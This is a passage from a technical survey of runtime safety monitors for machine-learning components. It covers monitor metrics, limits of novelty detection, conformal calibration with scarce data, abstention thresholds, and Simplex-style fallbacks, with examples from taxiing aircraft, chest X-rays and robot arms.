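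- safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
- residual hazard = S(perfect component) − S(with monitor)
- availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component. Nobody can compute the future course of every operation, so engineers estimate the scores on a labelled test set. For a classifier, the simplest choice is to set S to 0 when the answer is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and to 1 otherwise. This treats every error as equally harmful, but a hospital would want to count a missed cancer more heavily than a missed old fracture, which the formulas allow.

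For example, the detector whose images fail in pairs has about 127 failures in 100,000 approaches. A monitor that misses 10% of failures, combined with a fallback that fails 5% of the time, averts about 109 of them (the safety gain) and leaves about 18 (the residual hazard), which is under the limit of 20. If the monitor raises false alarms on 1% of the other approaches, the availability cost is about 1,000 unnecessary alarms.

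Those alarms can also do harm. If one in a hundred made the crew brake so hard that the result was as bad as a missed sign, there would be 10 more harmful events, for a total of 28. Safety gain can even be negative, for example if a monitor often makes a car stop suddenly on a motorway.

Common benchmark scores can make a poor monitor look good. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 99.87% of the runway detector's approaches. Many papers report the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. On these approaches, that setting would produce about 39 false alarms for every real failure.

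*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the three measures to compare monitors for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A monitor's scores apply only to the component and domain on which engineers measured them. If a hospital retrains its classifier, it has to score the monitor again, even if the monitor has not changed.

Engineers can better estimate how much harm a monitor prevents by running the same simulated scenario with and without it. Ferreira and colleagues describe an aircraft taxiing system whose four combined monitors prevented every runway departure in the test set. They also cite evidence that tests on stored images are too optimistic, because some safety violations appear only when the component controls a simulated vehicle.

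### A monitor trained on spoiled images

Developers who lack images of bad conditions can make them from images of good conditions. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) does this for a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clean test images.

They took 4,110 of these images and added haze and blur, each at five strengths including none, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination and gave all its images the same label. The label was normal driving if accuracy was at least 70%, reduced speed if it was between 40% and 70%, and stopping or handing over to a person if it was below 40%. Fifteen combinations fell into the top group, 7 into the middle and 3 into the bottom. They then trained a second network to predict the label from the image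 alone. It was right on 92% of test images, while always answering "normal" would be right on 60%.

The 92% is probably too high an estimate for new signs. Vardal and colleagues split the spoiled images at random, so the training set contained, on average, 19 of the 24 other versions of each test image. Splitting by original picture would have been a fairer test.

The labels also describe the image conditions, not whether the classifier is right. An image from a combination with 75% accuracy is labelled "normal" even if the classifier misreads it. The monitor therefore estimates how bad the haze and blur are, which helps in deciding whether to slow down, but its accuracy does not show how often it misses wrong answers. Vardal and colleagues add that badly chosen thresholds could cause so many false warnings that people switch the monitor off.

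The method needs no real examples of bad weather, which makes it attractive where data is sparse. But the developers have to know in advance which conditions to imitate. Applied to twelve scans of a rare disease, the method would produce 300 images, but they would show only twelve patients.

### Predicting a robot's failures

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that learns from actual failures. The monitored component is a robot policy, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The monitor is a probe, a small network that uses the policy's internal values at each moment to score the risk that the attempt will fail. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit that varies during the attempt and is set by conformal prediction from earlier successful attempts.

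An existing method, SAFE, trains the probe only on attempts in familiar conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues added attempts in altered conditions, which they call contrast sets. They put distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the robot again and recorded whether it succeeded. For a real robot arm controlled by a policy called π0, this gave them 76 attempts for training the probe, 53 of them failures, and 72 for setting the limit. The test conditions were even harder, with new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

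The table shows F1 scores averaged over nine alarm settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught.

| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row, but on the real robot with π0, both did worse than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule's score implies that about 58% of the test attempts failed. The comparison is a little harsh on the two monitors because some of the nine settings suit the task badly, but an engineer would have to know the good setting beforehand to benefit from it.

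Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under the curve of failures caught against false alarms. On the real robot with π0, contrast sets raised it from 0.26 to 0.38. Guessing scores 0.5 on the usual scale, but their scale seems to cover only part of the curve, since always predicting failure scores 0 on it. By this measure, SAFECAST separates failures from successes better than SAFE, but it is unclear from these figures whether either beats chance.

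The most promising result for low-data uses is that a probe trained entirely in simulation, with its limit set using real attempts, did better than a probe trained on the smaller set of real attempts. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that the monitor may still fail in conditions unlike those in their contrast sets.

### Why novelty detection is imperfect in principle

Better engineering can improve these monitors, but some errors would remain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) examines monitors that use the features or confidence scores of a network trained only on ordinary examples of its task. Such a monitor detects whether an input produces unusual values inside the network, which is different from detecting whether the input is new.

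Training encourages a network to keep information that helps with its task and lets it discard the rest. Suppose the state of the ribs never helps a classifier tell pneumonia from healthy lungs. Its internal values may then be the same for a patient with a rare bone disease as for a healthy patient. Any score computed from those values would also be the same, so no threshold could separate the two patients.

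Even when the features differ, the monitor needs a distance measure, and the best one depends on what the new inputs look like. If the training X-rays vary greatly in brightness, the Mahalanobis distance treats a change in brightness as minor. That is sensible for a new exposure setting but wrong for a disease that makes part of the lung look brighter. Developers who have never encountered the disease cannot choose the right measure for it.

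*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It also gives conditions, some of them realistic, under which learning is possible.

The simplest obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the same X-ray could come from a patient with a common disease or one with an unknown disease, any rule will sometimes be wrong about it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unlearnable even without overlap. An intuitive reason is that a finite set of examples doesn't determine where the ordinary inputs end, and an unfamiliar input may lie just beyond the examples or in a gap between them.

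The same paper also distinguishes uniform learning, where one number of examples is enough for every problem of a given kind, from non-uniform learning, where the number may depend on the particular problem. Several tasks that are impossible with uniform learning become possible with non-uniform learning. This helps less in a low-data application, because developers who don't know what the novelty will be cannot work out beforehand how many examples are enough.

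### Whether pretrained features help

Supporters of novelty detection can reply that developers need not rely on features learned for one narrow task, because a network pretrained on a broad collection of images may have learned to represent many things, including ribs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) builds on an earlier finding that features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, are effective for detecting anomalous images. In its own experiments, standard outlier-detection algorithms also worked reliably on features from a network trained for one task, and a supervised method worked better still.

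This is good evidence that novelty detection can be useful. The theoretical objections do not contradict it, because they show that some errors will remain but not how common they are. However, many benchmarks in this field create "new" inputs by adding a second dataset with different classes, and pictures of quite different objects are easier to detect as new than a rare disease on a familiar scanner.

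Pretrained features reduce the problem of discarded information, but choosing a distance is still difficult. A broad network may represent the make of the scanner more strongly than a small tumour. The monitor would then flag harmless scans from a new machine and miss the tumour. A supervised method can learn which differences matter, as the SAFECAST probe does, but it needs examples of failures or unusual inputs. The probe for the real π0 robot had 53 failures to learn from, while a hospital may have none.

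### What sparse data adds

A monitor built from few examples also estimates the normal range poorly. Suppose a box monitor stores the range of one feature over n independent training scans. The chance that an ordinary new scan falls outside that range is 2/(n + 1), which is 15% for twelve scans. If the monitor checks ten independent features, it will raise a false alarm on 81% of ordinary new scans. With a thousand training scans, the same ten-feature monitor would raise a false alarm on 2%. Developers can widen the ranges to reduce false alarms, but then the monitor will miss more unusual cases.

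*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates danger directly and is more cautious where it has less data. In one simulated test, an aircraft is coming in to land while vehicles move on the ground, and the monitor uses noisy observations of the vehicles to estimate the probability of a collision within the next few steps.

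The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. An ordinary version estimates each probability from how often the move occurred in the data. If a vehicle was at a rarely used junction three times and never crossed the runway, the estimated probability of crossing is zero, although three cases are compatible with a true probability of up to 63%. Skurka and colleagues instead learn a range for each probability. The ranges start wide and narrow as data arrives, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with them.

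In one test with two robots, the ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, usually slightly, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was largest in a constructed test with some very rarely visited states, where the ordinary model sometimes rated highly dangerous situations as low risk.

The method relies on engineers knowing which states matter. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables in a simple board-game test, the model with ranges also underestimated the risk in some cases. In their largest airport tests, every method gave estimates far from the correct ones or ran out of time. Because the method is cautious, the monitor will also raise more alarms in rare conditions until enough data has narrowed the ranges.

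## Deciding when the component should abstain

A monitor turns its signals into a score, and engineers have to choose the score at which the system stops relying on the component. At that point, the component, or a rule attached to it, can abstain, meaning it gives no answer. For example, an X-ray classifier that abstains sends the image to the radiologist without a finding. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), the idea goes back to Chow, who worked out the optimal tradeoff between errors and rejected cases.

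### Errors avoided and answers lost

Two measures describe an abstention rule. *ShiftGuard* (2026) defines both for a frozen image classifier:

- share answered = cases answered / all cases
- error among answered = wrong answers / cases answered

The second is undefined if the classifier answers nothing. *ShiftGuard* never replaces it with zero, because a classifier that always abstained would then look perfect.

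Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 80 wrong. The hospital refers the X-rays with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. With invented numbers, the trade might look like this:

| X-rays referred | X-rays answered | Wrong answers | Error among answered | Error over all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
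| 600 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The first 100 referrals avoid 35 errors, while the last 300 avoid only 10. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as an extra reading, the hospital should refer any X-ray with more than a 1 in 20 chance of error. By this rule, it should refer the first 300 as a group but not the next 300. Applying the rule to individual X-rays requires numerically accurate confidence scores. According to the Pap smear paper, researchers usually study either this accuracy or the ranking of cases, but not both.

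Safety calculations should use the last column because it gives errors per case received. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calls this measure generalized risk.

The four errors left in the bottom row are the ones the classifier was most confident about. They could all be X-rays of patients with a rare disease that the classifier mistakes for something common, and finding them would take a great many more referrals.

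Results on real images are less favourable than the invented ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers that screen retinal images for disease. For glaucoma, when the classifiers answered 90% of cases, the error was 14.5% with their ordinary confidence score and 10.8% with predictions averaged over several altered copies of each image. To reach 5% error, the averaging method could answer only about 61% of cases.

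### Split conformal prediction

Engineers have to estimate these error rates from labelled examples, and a threshold chosen because it did well on a small sample will often do worse on new cases. Conformal prediction corrects for this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which works with any trained model:

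1. Hold back n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose the acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
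4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and list all those at or below the threshold.

The component can then answer when the list holds exactly one entry and abstain when it holds several or none. The guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ Pr(the list contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", a word that abstention researchers also use for the share of cases a component answers.

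The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls at or below position k with probability k/(n + 1). The guarantee is the same for a poor model as for a good one, but the poor model's lists are longer.

A 5% error rate across all lists can mean a higher error rate among single answers, because lists with several entries are usually right. If the component answers 60% of cases and all the errors fall there, 8.3% of its answers are wrong. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, shows that two rules with similar coverage can differ a good deal in how often they abstain and how often a single answer is wrong. He proposes fixing the thresholds first and then measuring both rates on a second independent labelled set.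 *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) instead calibrates two thresholds, one for whether to answer and one for the length of the list, and keeps the average list as short as the targets allow.

### What few examples do to the guarantee

The threshold is finite only if k is no larger than n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 5% error rate therefore requires at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. With 18 examples, k is still 19, so the threshold is infinite and every list contains every possible answer.

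A calibration set of the minimum size guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all the sets that engineers might have drawn. A hospital draws one set and keeps the resulting threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the coverage of a single calibrated rule with a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where n is the number of calibration examples and the threshold is the k-th smallest score. With n = 19 and k = 19, the chance that true coverage is below c is c^19, so coverage falls below about 89% for 10% of calibration sets and below the promised 95% for 38% of them.

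The next table repeats this calculation for other targets. Its last column uses the condition α > 1 − δ^(1/n) from Zwart's paper, where δ is the accepted chance that the one rule in use fails to meet its target.

| Target error rate | Fewest examples | One calibration set in ten gives an error rate above | Examples for 95% confidence in the rule in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 23% | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 11% | 59 |
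| 1% | 99 | 2.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.23% | 2,995 |

A 5% error rate requires 59 examples, the same as the number of clean tests needed to show a failure probability below 5%. The numbers match because in both cases the evidence is that none of the 59 examples lay beyond the limit.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect on microscope images of colon tissue. The researchers trained a classifier of nine tissue types on 10,000 images and calibrated it many times for 90% coverage. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the beta distribution predicts. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images. Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee, which holds for any sample size, assumes fresh calibration before each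 round of use, which hospitals can't do. Their warning seems right for a hospital with ten scans, but the table shows that a moderately larger set can support a stronger claim.

Zwart's correction is to pick a stricter position in the ranking. With 50 examples and a 90% target, uncorrected calibration gave coverage below target in 43% of draws, and his correction reduced this to 3.4%. The corrected rule is set for about 4% error instead of 10%, so the component abstains more often. More data does not make uncorrected calibration fall short less often (48% of draws with 500 examples), because results then cluster evenly around the target, but it does make each shortfall smaller.

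A simpler mistake is to omit the "+ 1" in the formula for k. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measured the effect on a tool that detects citations that do not support a claim. With 25 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold calculated without the "+ 1" caught 84.8% of unsupported citations, and the one calculated with it caught 92.2%. By 200 examples, the two rates were almost equal.

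### Calibrating a warning system on unsafe cases

A warning system has to limit the share of dangerous situations that it misses, so its calibration set consists of dangerous situations. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, adapted the method to robotics for this purpose. Their system predicts a safety score for the near future, such as the distance between two cars. It compares a new situation's score with the scores that it gave to M past situations that turned out unsafe, and it raises an alarm unless the new one looks safer than nearly all of them. The miss rate is then at most:

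ε + 1/(M + 1)

The engineers choose ε. For a total of 5%, they need more than 19 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough to keep false alarms low as well.

The system's first tests used two sets of recorded driving, one with 50 to 70 unsafe examples and the other with about 50. Miss rates came within one or two percentage points of the target. On the first set, false alarms stayed well below 1%. In a test with a robot gripper, a 5% target produced a 5% miss rate and false alarms on 11% of grasps that would have succeeded. Raising the target to 10% reduced false alarms to 4%.

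If a fixed warning system missed nothing in thirty tests, that would show only that it misses fewer than about 10% of dangers. The conformal method can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% from the same thirty examples because its guarantee is weaker: it applies to each future danger separately, averaged over calibration sets, and allows several failures to occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that this may satisfy a driver who meets one serious danger in a lifetime, but is much less reassuring to a company with a large fleet.

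They also use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate that the stronger promise takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², or about 600 at ε = 5% and 95% confidence. The exact calculation above gives 59, roughly three times the minimum for the weaker promise. The stronger promise also causes more false alarms.

Unsafe examples are much harder to collect than safe ones. The runway detector whose images fail in pairs fails on about 13 approaches in 10,000. Calibrating a monitor to miss at most 10% of those failures takes at least 9 recorded failures, or about 7,000 approaches. For 95% confidence in that limit, it takes 29 failures and more than 22,000 approaches.

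In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) generated the unsafe examples in a simulator. Engineers know only roughly how a test aircraft will handle, so they varied the simulated aircraft's parameters until they had 50 runs in which sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with the nearest unsafe and safe examples. It reuses the 50 unsafe runs for calibration, so it needs no separate calibration set. Over ten repetitions, each tested on 500 runs, the miss rate stayed within the bound. The bound holds for real flights only if the simulator varies the parameters realistically. A quarter of a second also leaves a person very little time to act, whereas Pai allows the pilot three seconds for the runway alert.

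Some robot monitors are instead calibrated on successful runs, which are easier to obtain. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes one such monitor, and SAFECAST is another. Calibration on successes limits the rate of false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. A safety case that cites "a conformal guarantee" therefore has to state which of the two errors the guarantee limits.

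### Meeting the guarantee by raising an alarm every time

Luo and colleagues replaced their gripper's safety score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%, which is close to a constant alarm.

Having too few examples has the same effect, even when the score is excellent. Luo and colleagues prove a limit for warning rules that compare a new score only by rank with the scores of M unsafe examples. If such a rule must guarantee, for any data, that it misses at most a fraction ε of unsafe cases, its false alarm rate must be at least 1 − (1 + M)ε. A hospital that uses such a rule with twelve scans of a rare disease must therefore flag at least 35% of people without the disease to guarantee that it misses at most 5% of those who have it. To guarantee that it misses at most 1%, it must flag at least 87%.

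A monitor needs a limit on false alarms, which is easy to check because ordinary cases are plentiful. If the monitor flags none of 300 ordinary X-rays, the hospital can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%.

### Rare subgroups

The standard guarantee averages over all patients and calibration sets, so, like an overall safety objective, it can be met even when the classifier does badly on a rare disease. If 2% of X-rays show a disease that the classifier's lists never include, coverage can still reach 95%.

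*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that, without assumptions about the data, a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual input would have to produce intervals of infinite average length. Engineers can instead ask for a guarantee for each of a few named groups, but each group then needs its own examples.

The direct fix is to set a separate threshold for each disease. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that if a disease has fewer than 1/α − 1 examples, where α is the target miss rate, its threshold becomes infinite and every list includes it. At a 5% target, one disease with twelve examples would appear on the list for every X-ray, and the classifier could never give any other disease as its single answer. The lowest target that twelve examples can support is 1/13, or 7.7%, and even then the true miss rate would exceed 17%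 one time in ten.

Developers can instead group diseases whose scores behave alike and give each group one threshold. This needs 19 examples per group at a 5% target, but it relies on the rare disease resembling the others in its group. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes a method in which a disease with too few examples to place in a group gets the threshold computed from all cases, which provides no guarantee specific to that disease.

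Dividing the data by operating condition requires just as much extra data. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give the example of a model of stress in an aircraft's structure. Engineers want a separate error margin for each region, but some regions have very few samples. For the eight combinations of rain, wind and daylight in the CUBICS example, a 5% target requires at least 19 examples of each combination, even the rarest, or 152 in total.

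### Changed conditions

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose a forecaster took one of the FourCastNet models that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms and calibrated its error margins on ordinary cyclones. The margins would be narrow because the model's errors on those cyclones are modest, and its error on a Category 5 storm would far exceed them.

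Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set after conditions change, since about 50 unsafe examples are enough. This is realistic for a new X-ray machine that misreads common diseases, but impossible for a storm stronger than any on record.

Developers can also try to imitate the change beforehand. Rajaprakash and colleagues added their contrast sets to the calibration set without changing the probe's training. On the real robot with the π0 policy, this raised the area under the curve from 0.26 to 0.34. They do not assume that the altered attempts are exchangeable with those the robot will meet in use, so the gain is an experimental result without a guarantee.

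Robust conformal prediction keeps a guarantee as long as the new data stay within a stated distance of the calibration data. The larger that distance, the more calibration examples the method needs. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) estimated how far the new data were from the calibration data in their experiments, and in every setting the distance was greater than the method could allow.

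### Monitors that adjust their own threshold

Like Ferreira and colleagues, Lin and colleagues object to treating an unusual input as an unsafe one. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these changes, the system behaved very differently than in training, but the pole stayed up. Their monitor therefore predicts danger directly. It forecasts the next five time steps, computes the smallest safety margin over them (such as the distance to a wall minus 0.3 metres), and raises an alarm if that margin is smaller than an allowance for forecasting error.

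Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, sets that allowance and keeps changing it:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, δₜ is the rate used to set the allowance at step t, and γ controls how fast δₜ changes. The term eₜ is 1 if the monitor overestimated safety by more than the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each such error lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each step without one raises it by 0.0005. A lower δₜ means a larger allowance and more alarms.

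Tests of the monitor used a simulated small car driving along hallways. In one test, five of the car's 21 laser distance readings were missing, and in another, the readings contained heavy added noise. Recall is the share of coming safety violations that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Method | Recall, readings missing | Precision, readings missing | Recall, noise | Precision, noise |
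|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no allowance | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive conformal with retrained forecaster | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Adapting the allowance helped with noise, but when readings were missing it caught no more violations than ordinary conformal prediction. Retraining the forecaster on stretches where it had made large errors greatly improved results with missing readings. However, retraining requires data from the changed conditions, and it changes a model that engineers may have justified on the assumption that it stays frozen.

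The adaptive guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it applies only to average coverage over time. At the settings Lin and colleagues used, coverage over T steps is at least 0.9 − 21/T. The small car's longest run lasted 200 steps, for which the guarantee is only 79.5%. The guarantee comes within one percentage point of the 90% target after 2,100 steps. The errors can also cluster. A monitor that is too cautious on 1,000 easy steps and wrong on the next 100 has an error rate of about 9%, which is within the 10% target.

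The update also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the same rule to a controller, where the next measurement supplies the outcome. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. The runway detector nearly meets these conditions, because the airport chart shows after each approach whether a sign was there. In a hospital, the correct diagnosis may arrive weeks later or never. A forecaster who issues a three-day forecast of a record storm learns the error three days later, after the warning has either helped or failed.

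## Fallback: what the system does instead

When a component abstains or a monitor raises an alarm, the system still has to do something. A hospital can usually wait an hour for a radiologist to look at an X-ray again, but a taxiing aircraft keeps rolling towards the sign. Its engineers therefore have to choose a fallback in advance and make sure the fallback can act in time.

### Handing control to something simpler

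Control engineers have worked on this problem the longest. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced, a complex controller stays in charge only while a simple, verified controller could still rescue the system. Runtime assurance is the wider name for designs of this kind. At each time step:

1. The untrusted component proposes an action, such as continuing to taxi at 30 knots.
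2. A trusted monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to one step later.
3. If the trusted fallback could keep the system safe from that state, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

In the notation of *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the rule is roughly:

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C_S, and u_b otherwise

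Here u_des is the component's action, u_b is the fallback's action, φ(x, u_des) is the next state predicted from the present state x, and C_S is the safe set, meaning the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer save it. For a runway system with automatic brakes as its fallback, an aircraft at speed v that can slow at a rate a is in the safe set only if its distance d from the sign satisfies:

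d ≥ v² / (2a)

With the values that Pai uses, 15.43 m/s (30 knots) and 6 m/s², this distance is 19.8 metres.

The monitor also has to allow for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common technique of shrinking the safe set by the most that the state could change in one step. The runway monitor has to start the brakes at 21.4 metres if it checks ten times a second, and at 35.3 metres if it checks once a second.

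A rescue in May 2016 illustrates the rule, with a human as the untrusted controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warning and three radio calls from his instructor came in time, but he could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

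Runtime assurance suits low-data applications because engineers can calculate a braking distance without any examples of rare conditions. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety proof covers any action the complex controller might propose, so engineers do not have to repeat the proof after retraining the controller. Hobbs and colleagues still expect some confidence in the controller.

The guarantee holds only if the real system behaves like the mathematical model, which it would not on an icy taxiway. The monitor and fallback must also run correctly in every cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, because the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Engineers normally have to prove beforehand that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces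 that proof with checks during operation, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Correcting an output instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch discards the component's action completely. A safety filter changes it as little as it can:

u_act = the allowed action u closest to u_des that keeps the system in C_S

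Suppose the maximum safe taxiing speed in current visibility is 19 knots and a learned controller commands 25. A filter would reduce the command to 19. A Simplex switch would hand the aircraft to the backup controller, which might stop it.

According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs, and they can cause chattering, in which commands flip rapidly back and forth. The usual weakness of Simplex is excessive caution, because the complex controller may operate only where engineers have proved that the backup can recover. Jäger and colleagues enlarge that region by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and switching between them according to the situation.

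Neither technique transfers easily to the medical case. A filter requires a measure of how close one output is to another and a list of safe outputs. No diagnosis is a slightly safer version of another, and nobody knows which diagnoses are safe for a patient until the patient has been diagnosed. A filter on a storm forecast could reject impossible wind speeds, but it would miss a forecast that underestimates a Category 5 storm, because the wind speeds in that forecast are all possible.

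### Letting the monitor use the component's output

Simplex assumes that the monitor has access to the state of the system. When the untrusted component handles perception, the monitor needs another source for this information. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, uses a laser scanner and a simple geometric algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the settings. Engineers can use this condition to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the scanner has found, the car brakes to a full stop.

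The scanner cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car also stops for things beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops by letting the monitor use the neural network's lane detection. An obstacle in the car's own lane still triggers the brakes, while one in a neighbouring lane only makes the car release the throttle. Designers usually forbid trusted monitors from using the output of learned components, because a fault could then spread to the monitor.

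Bansal and colleagues prove that the exception is safe if the monitor uses only functions that neither feed into the obstacle detector nor take anything from it. The system is then as safe as before when only the obstacle detector fails. This condition excludes anything the detector relies on, such as shared image processing, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and its monitor.

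When lane and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is worse than the old one. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the monitor. With both faults present, the chance of unsafe driving is:

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor

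If each value were one half, these would be 50%, 62.5% and 75%. Bansal and colleagues accept the loss because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails.

Their definition of independence is weak because it treats two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both rely on the same camera or the same earlier processing stage. Low sun could then make both fail at once. In the experiments, lane detection and obstacle detection come from one driving model, and the team assumes that lane detection is correct.

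The experiments simulated driving in clear daylight with no traffic. The team made the driving model miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed, in about 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 1 route completed |
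| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 7 routes completed, in about 15 seconds |

The increase from one completed route to seven is a real gain, but it comes from only ten runs, and the proof covers only stationary obstacles and working sensors. A second feature sends the monitor's findings back to the driving software, which can then plan a new path before the monitor intervenes. The team tested this feature separately in another simulator, where the car avoided an emergency stop and finished in 29 of 39 runs.

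### How long the taxiing aircraft has

The runway alert depends on a pilot's response, which takes up most of the available time. The design requires detection from up to 85 metres. At 15.43 m/s, the aircraft covers 46.3 metres during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react and another 19.8 metres while braking, so it needs 66.1 metres to stop. That leaves 18.9 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to collect twelve images, confirm the sign and warn the crew, which requires about ten images a second.

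Small changes in the assumptions alter this margin a great deal.

| Situation | Distance needed to stop | Time left to detect and warn |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot brakes, as assumed | 66.1 m | 1.2 s |
| Pilot takes four seconds to react | 81.6 m | 0.2 s |
| Slippery surface halves the braking | 86.0 m | None |
| Aircraft taxis at 20 knots | 39.7 m | 4.4 s |
| System brakes automatically | 19.8 m | 4.2 s |

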